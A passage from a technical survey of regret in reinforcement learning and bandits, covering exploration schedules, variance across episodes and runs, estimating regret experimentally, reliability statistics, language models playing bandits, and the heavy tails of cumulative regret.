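The rule only forces the agent to reconsider, so the agent could choose the same bad policy again. It soon stops doing so because new data affect good and bad policies differently. A bad policy relies on actions observed only about log t times, so a few more observations shrink their confidence regions and lower the policy's optimistic value. An optimal policy uses actions observed a number of times proportional to t, so a few more observations have almost no effect beyond small random movements. Boone and Gaujal call this the shrinking–shaking effect.

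They prove three results for KLUCRL with the new rule:

- **Worst-case regret** is of order DS√(AT log T), as with the doubling trick, if f shrinks no faster than 1/√t. D is the diameter, the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the quickest policy.
- **Regret on a fixed MDP** is of order (log T)(log log T), which is a factor of log log T more than with the doubling trick.
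- **Regret of exploration** is of order log W if f shrinks faster than 1/log t.

The choice f(t) = √(log t / t) satisfies both conditions on f. The last two results need further assumptions:

- The agent can reach every state from every other.
- Small changes in the rewards don't change which actions are optimal. This is true of almost all MDPs.
- Exploration must continue forever. In some MDPs it need not, because good behaviour already produces all the necessary information, and the regret of exploration is then undefined.
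- Every action can give a reward of either 0 or 1. It can also lead to every state, unless the agent knows in advance which transitions are possible.

The last assumption is the most restrictive, since in many tasks an action can lead to only a few states. All the results on the regret of exploration also concern the limit of a very long run, so we can't tell from them how soon bad stretches become short.

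The extra computation depends on f. In the slides for a 2024 talk, *The Sliding Regret*, Boone and Gaujal bound the number of stretches by order SA(log T)/f(T). For 200,000 steps and f(t) = √(log t / t), the bound is about 1,600 per state-action pair, ignoring constants, compared with about 18 for the doubling trick. The new rule still ran about ten times faster than the performance test on a ten-state version of River-Swim, a standard benchmark in which the agent must move against a current to reach the best reward.

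### Experiments with KLUCRL

In a single run of 200,000 steps, KLUCRL with the doubling trick had bad stretches that grew longer over time, even after the initial learning phase. With the new rule, these stretches were much shorter and the regret curve was smoother.

Boone and Gaujal also tested KLUCRL, UCRL2 and a variant called UCRL2B on a randomly generated MDP with 5 states and 2 actions. Averaged over 256 runs, all three had lower total regret with the new rule. The plotted single runs also had shorter bad stretches, although Boone and Gaujal selected these runs for readability. One of them, a run of KLUCRL with the new rule, still had a long bad stretch. This is consistent with the theory, because the regret of exploration is an average over returns, so occasional bad stretches can still be long.

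The experiments estimated the regret of exploration by running the algorithms for a million steps on a three-state River-Swim and recording the highest expected regret over the next W steps among exploration times after step 100,000. For all three algorithms, this maximum grew linearly with W under the doubling trick and more slowly under the new rule. These are small problems, and a maximum over a finite run can only approximate a limit.

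### Comparing the two measures

ULI limits how bad any single episode can be and, once its bound is low enough, rules out late returns to clearly worse policies. The regret of exploration allows these returns as long as they add little regret on average. The table applies both ideas to the bandit with means of 0.6 and 0.5.

| Algorithm | Late returns to the worse arm | Near-optimal ULI | Sublinear expected regret for all time |
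|---|---|---|---|
| Successive elimination | None, with probability at least 1 − δ | Yes | No |
| lil'UCB | Finitely many, with probability at least 1 − δ, but possibly very late | No | No |
| UCB | Endless, about seven rounds each on average | No | Yes |
| UCB with the doubling trick | Endless and increasingly long | No | Yes |
| Thompson sampling | Endless, one round at a time | No | Yes |

One objection to both measures is that a learner needs some late exploration to correct its mistakes. Boone and Gaujal agree that bad stretches are "generally inevitable", because the agent has to check that actions that look bad really are bad. They criticize the doubling trick for making these stretches much longer than the checking requires.

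Liu and colleagues instead accept a small probability of permanent error. They aim for low regret with high probability rather than in expectation, and argue that patients in a clinical trial should receive better treatments as data accumulate. If δ is 0.01, successive elimination permanently drops the better drug in at most one trial in a hundred. Thompson sampling never does, but if any trial continues long enough, some later patients will receive the worse drug.

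## Measuring variance within an episode, across episodes and across runs

An agent's results become uneven when it goes back to a worse arm late in a run, but they would vary even if the policy never changed. Variance in rewards has three sources: luck under a fixed policy, changes of policy between episodes, and differences between training runs. These sources need different remedies. For example, averaging over more episodes reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a run that has settled on the wrong policy.

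### Splitting the variance

Suppose an observer picks one of a run's K episodes at random and looks at its realised shortfall, V⋆ − G_k. This is the per-episode regret Δ_k plus a luck term, V(π_k) − G_k. Take the run's policies as given, and let m be the average of the Δ_k. The average squared distance of the shortfall from m is then

E[(Δ − m)²] + 2·E[(Δ − m) × luck] + E[luck²].

The middle term is zero, because luck averages zero for each policy, whatever its regret. This leaves

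variance of the shortfall = average luck variance + variance of Δ_k across episodes.

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. Since V⋆ is a constant, the rewards themselves have the same variance and the same split.

Suppose the best policy for a task earns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The agent uses this policy except in every tenth episode, when it uses one that always earns 0. The best policy's reward has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the other policy's has none, so luck contributes 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. Regret is 0.9 in a tenth of the episodes and 0 in the rest, with a mean of 0.09, so policy changes contribute 0.1 × 0.81² + 0.9 × 0.09² = 0.0729. The total variance of reward across episodes is 0.1539.

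When every reward is 0 or 1, the total variance depends only on the overall success rate, so it can't show whether the policy changed. An agent that always plays a policy with a success probability of 0.81 has the same total variance as an agent whose policy changes but whose overall success rate is also 0.81. For the first agent, all of that variance comes from chance.

With several runs, the law applies again and adds a third term, the variance between the runs' average regrets. The relative sizes of the three terms depend on what is measured. For the crude bandit learner, which tries each arm once and stays with the winner, consider the reward in one round picked at random from a random run of 100 rounds. Luck contributes 0.2445 to its variance, or 99% of the total, while policy changes within the run contribute 0.0001 and differences between runs 0.0024.

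Over a whole run, however, good and bad luck partly cancel, while a wrong choice of arm lowers the expected reward in every round. Luck and differences between runs each contribute about 24 to the variance of the total reward over 100 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, luck contributes about 2,400 and differences between runs contribute about 247,000, or 99% of the total variance.

### Improvement as a source of variance

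Improvement during training also increases the variance across episodes. An agent whose regret falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 100 episodes has a variance of 0.085, while one that stays at a regret of 1 has a variance of 0. Learner B improves once and keeps the improvement, but it has the same variance, 0.09, as learner C, which fails in every tenth episode.

One remedy is to measure variance within short windows. In blocks of ten episodes, B's regret has zero variance within every block, because it is 1 throughout the first block and 0 in all later ones. C's variance is 0.09 in every block. The result depends on the window length, since B's first block has a variance of 0.25 if the blocks are 20 episodes long.

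Another remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. Steady improvement then becomes a constant with no variance. B's 99 changes have a variance of 0.01, since only one is nonzero, and C's have a variance of 0.19. However, if the values are estimates with independent errors, differencing doubles the noise variance, because each change contains two errors.

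Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, preferred differencing training curves to subtracting a fitted trend line, arguing that shocks in the curves accumulate, as in a random walk. Their evidence is mixed. After differencing, a standard test rejected the random-walk hypothesis for 92% of the training runs they examined, but it also rejected the hypothesis for 72% before differencing.

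### What "variance-dependent" regret bounds measure

Some theoretical papers prove "variance-dependent" regret bounds, in which the variance measures the randomness of the environment, not the spread of regret across episodes or runs.

Zhou, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*, take the variance of an episode's total reward under a fixed policy, which is the luck variance from above. They define Var⋆ as its highest value over all deterministic policies and start states. For problems with the same transitions at every step and a total reward of at most 1, their algorithm MVP-V, a variant of MVP, has a regret of at most order

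√(Var⋆ × SAK) + ΓSA,

leaving out logarithms. Γ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. With 10 states, 4 actions and a million episodes, the first term is about 3,200 if Var⋆ has its maximum value of 0.25, and 320 if Var⋆ is 0.0025. In a deterministic environment it disappears, and the bound is 40 plus logarithmic factors.

The agent's regret can still vary a lot from episode to episode in such an environment. The combination lock is deterministic, so Var⋆ is 0. But an agent that fails ten times and then knows the combination has the same per-episode regrets as learner B, with a variance of 0.09 over 100 episodes.

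Environmental randomness can also be measured in other ways. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) adds up the variance of the next state's optimal value over the steps the agent actually takes. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) uses a separate variance for each state, which can give a smaller bound than one maximum for the whole problem. According to *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, bounds that also depend on the gaps between actions must include a separate variance for each state and step, even for states that are hard to reach.

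### Estimating regret in experiments

To compute regret, an experimenter needs the optimal value V⋆ and the value of the agent's current policy. In a simulated bandit, the experimenter sets the arms' means and so knows both. Experimenters can also calculate the optimum in some larger tasks. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player samples the buttons 2 to 15 times and then names the odd one out. By exact calculation, the best strategy succeeds 67.8% of the time. Human players averaged about 61%, a regret of about 0.07 per game.

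Nobody knows the optimal policy for complex tasks, so *No Regrets* (2024) calls computing regret on them intractable. The problem is pressing in unsupervised environment design, where a program generates training levels on which the agent's regret is high. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes a common substitute for V⋆, the highest return the agent has achieved on a level so far. Another method, positive value loss, estimates regret by averaging the amounts by which returns exceed the agent's own predictions. This estimate depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor.

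These substitutes can underestimate or overestimate regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) points out that in a deterministic environment, the best result so far is a lower bound on the optimum. If an agent has never opened the combination lock, its best return and estimated regret are both 0, although its true regret is close to 1. With random rewards, the best return may be due to luck. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 will soon achieve a return of 1, so its estimated regret is 0.1 even if it is optimal. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that such errors can lead the generator to favour tasks where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

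Even a small error in V⋆ distorts the growth of cumulative regret, because it enters the sum in every episode. If the value used for V⋆ is 0.01 too high, it adds 100 to the measured regret after 10,000 episodes. For an agent whose true regret is √K, this would double the measured regret at that point, and the measured regret would eventually grow linearly.

Comparing the regret of two algorithms doesn't require knowing V⋆ if both face the same optimum, because V⋆ cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods this way, using the difference between their total rewards. This difference shows which method has lower regret, but not whether either has low regret.

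The value of the current policy also has to be estimated. The usual method is to freeze the policy, run it for a number of test episodes and average the rewards. For a policy with a success probability of 0.9, the average over 100 test episodes has a standard error of 0.03, and reducing this to 0.01 takes 900 episodes. This leads to several biases:

- Leftover luck inflates the variance across episodes. With ten test episodes per policy in the earlier example, the estimated variance from policy changes is on average 0.0729 + 0.081/10 = 0.081. The experimenter can estimate the excess and subtract it.
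- Estimates of regret can be negative. Replacing negative values with zero makes an optimal policy look worse than it is, by about 0.012 on average if the standard error is 0.03.
- Picking the policy with the highest test score as the substitute optimum favours lucky scores. Among 20 policies that all have a success probability of 0.9, the best score over 100 episodes is typically about 0.95. Retesting the winner on new episodes removes this bias.
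- Testers often switch off exploration. The agent that knows the better arm but picks at random 10% of the time then has a measured regret of 0, although it loses 0.005 per round in training.
- Tests at regular intervals can miss regular failures. Learner C has a regret of 1 if the tests fall on episodes 10, 20, 30 and so on, and 0 if they fall on episodes 5, 15 and 25.

### Reading a cumulative-reward curve

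Plotting the total reward so far doesn't require knowing V⋆ or the policies' values. artint.info's *Evaluating RL Algorithms*, a page from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, recommends checking three features of this curve. The slope after the algorithm has stabilised shows how good its policy is. The minimum shows how much reward the algorithm sacrifices before it starts to improve, and the zero crossing shows when it has regained that reward.

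Suppose an agent averages −2 per episode for 50 episodes and 1 per episode after that. Its expected cumulative reward falls to −100 at episode 50, returns to zero at episode 150 and keeps rising by 1 per episode. If the best policy earns 1.5 per episode, the agent's expected cumulative regret is 175 at episode 50 and then grows by 0.5 per episode. The steady rise in cumulative reward can be mistaken for success even though the agent has settled on a suboptimal policy and its regret is growing linearly.

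The minimum and zero crossing are useful only if a reward of zero means something, such as breaking even. Adding 3 to every reward would make the curve rise from the start, with neither a minimum nor a crossing, but would not change the regret. When zero has no such meaning, artint.info recommends comparing the curve with the curve for some reasonable behaviour on the task.

The slope also depends on whether the agent is still exploring. In the textbook's example, the agent explores on 20% of its steps for the first 100,000 steps and not at all for the next 100,000, so only the second half shows the value of the learned policy by itself. The example's four runs use different settings and random choices, and one curve stays above the others throughout. Comparing algorithms takes several runs of each, because the same algorithm can vary greatly between runs (artint.info).

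### Measures of reliability

Chan and colleagues proposed separate measures for variation over time, between runs and between repeated episodes of the final policy. For each, they measure the typical spread with the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and the worst cases with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst few per cent of results.

| | Typical spread | Worst cases |
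|---|---|---|
| Over time, within a run | Interquartile range of the changes in performance, in a moving window | Average of the largest drops from one test to the next, and of the largest drops below the earlier peak |
| Between runs | Interquartile range of the runs' smoothed performance | Average final performance of the worst runs |
| Between episodes of the final policy | Interquartile range of the rewards | Average reward of the worst episodes |

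Both columns are necessary because the interquartile range can miss drops in performance, as it does for learner C. Of the 99 changes in C's regret, 80 are zero, so their interquartile range is 0. Ten of the other changes are drops in performance of 1, so the average of the worst 5% is also a drop of 1, while learner B has no drops.

Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robot-control tasks, with 30 training runs of two million steps for each algorithm on each task. They then ran each final policy 30 times. Soft actor-critic and TD3 had similar median performance, the highest of the five. Soft actor-critic was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training, but both were relatively unreliable after training. Chan and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 60 Atari games, where Rainbow had better median performance than IQN but was less reliable on many of the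 measures.

These comparisons used rankings, which don't show how large the differences were. The Atari data contained only five runs per game, so the "worst 5%" of runs was in effect the single worst run. Researchers still use these measures. For example, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies them to agents trained with different reward functions. It measures dispersion over time and between runs, and CVaR for the final policies.

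### Confidence intervals and the number of runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that 3 to 10 runs per task were common at the time, and that many papers reported averages or medians without any measure of uncertainty.

To find out how much this mattered, they ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps per game. They then repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs, treating each sample as a separate study. The median score over the games varied so much that a reliable comparison required about 50 to 100 runs. The median was also biased, and for one algorithm, using 5 runs instead of 100 changed its expected value by 0.03, more than a third of the algorithm's average improvement of 0.08 over a competitor.

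Some papers also reported the highest test score reached during training instead of the final performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice could affect results more than the choice of algorithm, and that it had made one algorithm look better than another that was probably superior.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends that researchers with only a few runs report a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. This method redraws the runs for each game at random, with replacement, and recalculates the overall score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. With only three runs, such intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

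Agarwal and colleagues prefer to summarize scores with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. It needs fewer runs than the median and is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. But an algorithm that fails in 20% of its runs can have nearly the same interquartile mean as one that never fails. They therefore also recommend performance profiles, which show the fraction of runs above each score.

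A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show how much runs differ. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the 95% interval is about ±0.02 with 25 runs and ±0.01 with 100, but the next run can still easily be 0.05 from the mean. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains a chosen share of all runs.

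Detecting small improvements takes many runs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d, each algorithm needs about

15.7 × (standard deviation / d)²

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training with reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs. It calculates that detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. It adds that "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds", where a seed is the number that sets a run's random choices.

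Fast simulators have made it practical to do more runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran every method 20 times on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the mean score with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first few happened to have similar scores. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% of the mean with 20 runs, because the agent occasionally learned nothing useful.

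*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 runs per method and paired them, so that run i of each method began with the same random state. Pairing makes a comparison more precise if paired runs tend to do well or badly together. Even with 50 successes in 50 runs, the 95% interval for a new run's chance of success is 92.9% to 100%.

The same experiments show how variation within a run can increase the measured variance between runs. Over the last 20 tests of a run, the typical standard deviation of test scores was 5 to 21 points for the standard algorithm, DQN, and at most 0.6 for the new method. The DQN runs appeared to differ more from one another when the experimenters used only each run's final test instead of averaging its last few.

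In language model training, the relative size of each source of variance depends on the experiment. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, and most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the limited number of test tasks. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and a 27% success rate, sampling alone gives a standard error of 4.4 points.

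With three runs, even the direction of an effect may be unclear. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning and obtained +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with three seeds. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, but treating the three runs as a sample gives a 95% interval for the mean of about −0.20 to 0.26. Repeated runs also matter when an agent has a safety limit. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports five paired reruns in which returns differed by up to 47%. In four of the pairs, the safety costs differed more than twofold at some point in training.

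### Language models as bandit players

A language model can also play a bandit without further training. After each round, it receives a prompt with the results so far and an instruction to choose the next arm.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. In their main problem, the best of five arms had a mean of 0.6 and the others 0.4. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 rounds, and in more than 60% of them it stopped choosing the best arm after an early stage, which they call a suffix failure. A run that never chooses the best arm has a regret of 100 after 500 rounds, while one that finds it at once has a regret near 0, so an average over both kinds of run does not describe either kind.

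These failures were not apparent from average rewards in shorter experiments. In ten runs of 100 rounds, GPT-4's median reward with the basic prompt was 0.63, on a scale where always choosing a worse arm gives an expected 0 and always choosing the best gives 1. UCB scored 0.55. Yet in half of its runs, GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds, compared with 2% of UCB's runs. GPT-4's successful runs settled on the best arm early and lost less reward to exploration, which offset the failures.

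The suffix failure frequency needs fewer and shorter runs than total reward to detect this pattern. It misses the opposite problem, an agent that keeps choosing all arms about equally often, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tracked how often each agent chose its least-used arm. The only combination of model and prompt that passed both tests was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a summary of each arm's average reward. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, 3% had suffix failures, compared with 12% when the prompt listed the raw results instead of the summary.

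Later work has looked for the cause. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. Reasoning models were the most promising at exploitation, which means choosing well from existing data. Language models helped with exploration mainly by suggesting candidates when there were many meaningful actions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that Google's Gemma 2 models reasoned correctly 87% of the time but often didn't act on that reasoning. When their reasoning was correct, they chose the best-looking arm among those already tried in 58% of cases and the optimal action in only 21%. Further training with reinforcement learning lowered their cumulative regret.

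In the button game of Guiomar and colleagues, extended reasoning also helped models more with interpreting evidence than with collecting it. On average across eight models, it reduced the loss from poor final choices by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor sampling by 3.0.

Some newer models still commit early. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model choose which of two other agents should answer arithmetic questions. The agents were correct with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, as in the two-armed bandit from the earlier examples. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to choose one agent almost every time, often the worse one.

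Choi and colleagues then gave the Qwen model different kinds of help, with the agents' success probabilities set to 0.6 and 0.4. A run counts as "locked in" if the model chose the worse agent in most of the last ten rounds.

| Method | Runs locked in to the worse agent | Average cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt only | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen with the UCB formula in the prompt | 23.3% | 13.5 |
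| Qwen with calculated UCB scores | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB without a language model | 0% | 9.8 |

The model could follow an exploration strategy if a separate program did the arithmetic, but it did not reliably do so from the formula.

The names of the arms also affect a language model's regret. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each arm once would identify the best. Cumulative regret was scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. With random strings as labels, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 to 0.16. When the worst arm was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the scenario, while Gemini's rose only to between 0.17 and 0.27. Labels that drew on general knowledge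 raised Gemini's regret to 0.56 in one scenario.

These results are averages of ten runs per condition, enough to establish effects this large but not small ones. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) states generally that regret minimisation remains unsolved for current language models, but this conflicts with the results here, where Gemini matched UCB when the labels were neutral. None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Newer work at least reports results better. *DORA Explorer* (2026), for example, gives both cumulative regret and suffix failure frequency.

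### Regret within a chain of reasoning

Cumulative regret can also measure progress within a single answer. A reasoning model writes a long series of attempts, checks and corrections before it answers. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divide this text into segments and treat each as an episode. After each segment they can interrupt the model, ask for its best answer and estimate its chance of being right. Regret is the sum, over all the segments, of

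the best achievable chance of success at that point − the model's chance of success if it answers now.

For example, suppose the best achievable chance is always 0.8, and the model's chance after each of four segments is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its regret is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2. If its chance stays at 0.2 for three segments and then jumps to 0.8, its regret is 1.8, although the final answer is just as good. Low regret means the model would do well even if it had to stop early.

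The best achievable chance of a correct answer is unknown in practice, so Qu and colleagues first checked whether accuracy rose from one segment to the next in a 32-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose steadily in answers with 6 to 10 segments, but in answers with 41 to 45, later segments often failed to raise it and sometimes lowered it. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several answers worked better.

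They then trained smaller models with a bonus for progress, the change in the chance of success from one segment to the next. Total progress over an answer is the final chance minus the initial one, which is 0.6 in both examples above. The training method therefore rewards each segment for its own progress, given the text before it.

On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised one model's average score from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0% for training that rewarded only correct final answers. A second model's score rose from 54.5% to 55.9%, compared with 55.0% for answer-only training. Qu and colleagues averaged 20 answers per problem, which reduces random variation in test scores but not differences between training runs. The gains of 1.1 and 0.9 points over answer-only training are about as large as the standard deviation between runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, although that experiment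 used a larger model and different tasks. The reduction in length was much larger. On one benchmark, the trained model needed about a fifth as many tokens (pieces of text) as the original model to reach the same accuracy.

*MAGE* (2026) applies a similar reward to language agents that attempt a task several times and reflect on each attempt. The reward for an attempt is its score minus the previous attempt's score. Later improvements count for less, so an agent that improves early earns more than one that reaches the same final score later.

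## How widely cumulative regret varies between runs

An algorithm can have low expected regret and still have very high regret in a few runs. Suppose that 9,999 runs in 10,000 end with a regret of 37 and one ends with 5,000. The mean is 37.5, barely above the usual result, but the standard deviation between runs is about 50. An experimenter who does a few dozen runs will almost certainly see a regret of 37 in every one.

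Many standard bandit algorithms have rare runs with very high regret. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2023) study algorithms such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling, whose expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound. They prove that these high-regret runs can be about as likely as possible without making expected regret grow faster than logarithmically.

### The spread of typical runs

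Most runs are unremarkable. Fan and Glynn had earlier proved a central limit theorem for the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling on arms whose rewards follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1. With two arms and a gap of g, regret after many rounds T is approximately normal, with

mean ≈ (2/g) ln T and variance ≈ (8/g²) ln T.

For a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the mean regret is 36.8 and the variance is 295, so the standard deviation is about 17. By this approximation, 95% of runs end with regret between 3 and 70. The standard deviation falls from 47% of the mean after 10,000 rounds to 38% after a million, so the spread among typical runs slowly shrinks relative to the mean.

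This spread comes only from how often each run pulls the worse arm. It excludes the random noise in the rewards, which has a standard deviation of 100 when summed over 10,000 rounds.

A central limit theorem describes how regret is distributed across nearly all runs. Runs whose probability shrinks to zero as T grows have no effect on the limiting bell curve, however large their regret. They can still dominate the variance, because variance weights each run by its squared distance from the mean.

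### A tail of roughly 1/x

The regret tail is the probability that cumulative regret exceeds a large value x. For a normal distribution this probability falls extremely fast. Fan and Glynn's main theorem says that for an algorithm matching the Lai–Robbins bound,

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for large T and for x between any small power of T and a constant fraction of T. Apart from the cut-off at the largest possible regret, this is the tail of a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a distribution with no finite variance.

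Here ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides' logarithms tends to 1, so 100/x or (ln x)²/x would also count as "about 1/x". The theorem gives the power of x but not the constant.

The tail cannot be much heavier, because by Markov's inequality the probability that regret exceeds cT is at most E[R(T)]/(cT), which is of order (ln T)/T when expected regret is logarithmic. These algorithms therefore have close to the highest probability of linear regret that is possible given their expected regret.

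The result holds for every bandit in the class when the rewards have a continuous distribution and very low rewards are rare enough, as with Gaussian rewards. With rewards of 0 or 1, the tail is somewhat lighter, but it approaches 1/x as the best two arms become closer to equal.

### An unlucky start

Bad runs usually begin with a few poor rewards from the best arm, as they do with UCB. With a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) for an arm pulled n times by round t, UCB matches the Lai–Robbins bound on Gaussian arms with variance 1.

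If the gap is 0.5 and the first reward from the better arm is z below that arm's mean, the better arm looks z − 0.5 worse than the other one. UCB won't pull it again until its bonus, √(2 ln t), exceeds this difference. That happens at about round e^((z − 0.5)²/2), or slightly later because the other arm has a small bonus too.

| First reward of the better arm | Probability of a reward at least this low | Round of the second try |
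|---|---|---|
| 4 below its mean | 1 in 32,000 | 740 |
| 5 below its mean | 1 in 3.5 million | 28,000 |
| 6 below its mean | 1 in a billion | 3.8 million |

UCB loses 0.5 in nearly every round of the wait. It always returns to the better arm eventually, but the run may end first.

The probability of the bad reward falls roughly like e^(−z²/2), and the wait grows like e^((z − 0.5)²/2). The exponents are nearly equal and opposite, which produces the 1/x. Between the first two rows, the probability scales as the wait to the power −1.29. Between the last two, the power is −1.16, and it approaches −1 very slowly.

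With rewards of 0 or 1, a single reward can't be arbitrarily bad, so it takes a run of zeros to make the algorithm underestimate an arm badly. In the bandit with means of 0.6 and 0.5, if the better arm gives n zeros in a row, KL-UCB doesn't choose it again until about round 2^n. The probability of n zeros is 0.4^n, so the chance of a wait longer than x rounds is about x^(−1.32). Ten zeros in a row have a probability of about 1 in 9,500 and stop KL-UCB from choosing the better arm for about a thousand rounds.

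The opposite mistake, overrating the worse arm, is much less likely to cause very large regret. The agent keeps pulling an overrated arm and collecting evidence about it, whereas it gets no new evidence about an underrated arm while ignoring it. To lose an amount proportional to T by overrating the worse arm, the agent would have to receive unusually high rewards in a constant fraction of all rounds, and the probability of that falls exponentially in T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with very large regret, the average reward of the worse arm stays close to its true mean.

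Their proof extends the argument to every algorithm that matches the Lai–Robbins bound. As in the proof by Bubeck and colleagues about simple regret, an agent with low regret gives up on a good arm if its first few pulls go badly. Here, about ln T bad pulls are enough, up to a constant factor. The probability of that many bad pulls is exponentially small in ln T, so it decays as a power of T.

### Why the true variance keeps growing

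Fan and Glynn show that for these heavy-tailed algorithms, the average of R(T)² grows at least about as fast as T, in the sense that it eventually exceeds T^a for every a < 1. It can't grow much faster, because regret is at most gT and expected regret is of order ln T, which limits the average of R(T)² to order T ln T. The variance in the central limit theorem grows only like ln T, so the true variance is far larger over long enough runs.

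One can estimate part of the difference for UCB with a gap of 0.5 by counting only the runs in which UCB pulls the better arm just once. Each of these runs has a cumulative regret of almost T/2.

| Rounds T | Variance of typical runs | Probability of only one try | Variance added by such runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 295 | 1 in a million | 25 |
| 1 million | 442 | 1 in 230 million | 1,100 |
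| 100 million | 589 | 1 in 40 billion | 63,000 |

At 10,000 rounds, these runs add less than a tenth to the variance, so a standard deviation of 17 is roughly right. At 100 million rounds, the typical standard deviation is 24, but the true standard deviation is at least 250. Runs that return to the better arm after two or more bad pulls, or only late in the run, increase the variance further.

The cause of the extra variance becomes harder to find as it becomes more important. In 50 runs of 10,000 rounds, the chance of seeing at least one of these failures is 1 in 20,000, and in longer runs each failure is rarer. Without any failures in the sample, the standard deviation would match the central limit theorem's prediction and appear to confirm it. A bootstrap would not help, because it only resamples the existing runs.

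For the bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 and means of 0.6 and 0.5, the same calculation with a tail of x^(−1.32) gives a second moment that grows like T^0.68, which is slower than for Gaussian arms but still faster than any power of ln T.

### Rewards that do not fit the model

The tail becomes heavier if the rewards are noisier than the algorithm assumes. Suppose that its bonus suits a variance of σ² but the true variance is σ₀². A low reward is then more likely, while the wait after it stays the same. For KL-UCB on two Gaussian arms, Fan and Glynn find

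P(R(T) > x) ≈ x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the tail is about 1/√x. Expected regret then grows at least roughly as fast as √T, rather than like ln T. In the example with a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the probability that UCB tries the better arm only once rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 2,500.

In principle, any underestimate of the variance ends logarithmic growth, but small errors may not matter in practice. If the true variance is 10% higher than assumed, expected regret grows at least roughly like T^0.09, which overtakes ln T only after about 5 × 10^17 rounds, ignoring constants.

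Correlation between rewards has a similar effect, even if the algorithm has the right mean and variance for each individual reward. In one of Fan and Glynn's models, each reward from an arm depends partly on the arm's previous reward, with a correlation of β₀. Bad rewards then cluster, which makes an unlucky start more likely. The tail of the regret distribution is at least as heavy as x^(−(1−β₀)/(1+β₀)). For a correlation of 0.3, the exponent is −0.54, so expected regret grows at least roughly like T^0.46.

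They also calculate exponents for rewards of 0 or 1. In one example, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the next best 70%. With independent rewards, the exponent is −1.34. If the best arm instead succeeds 85% of the time after a success and 60% after a failure, its overall success rate is still 80%, but the exponent is −0.76.

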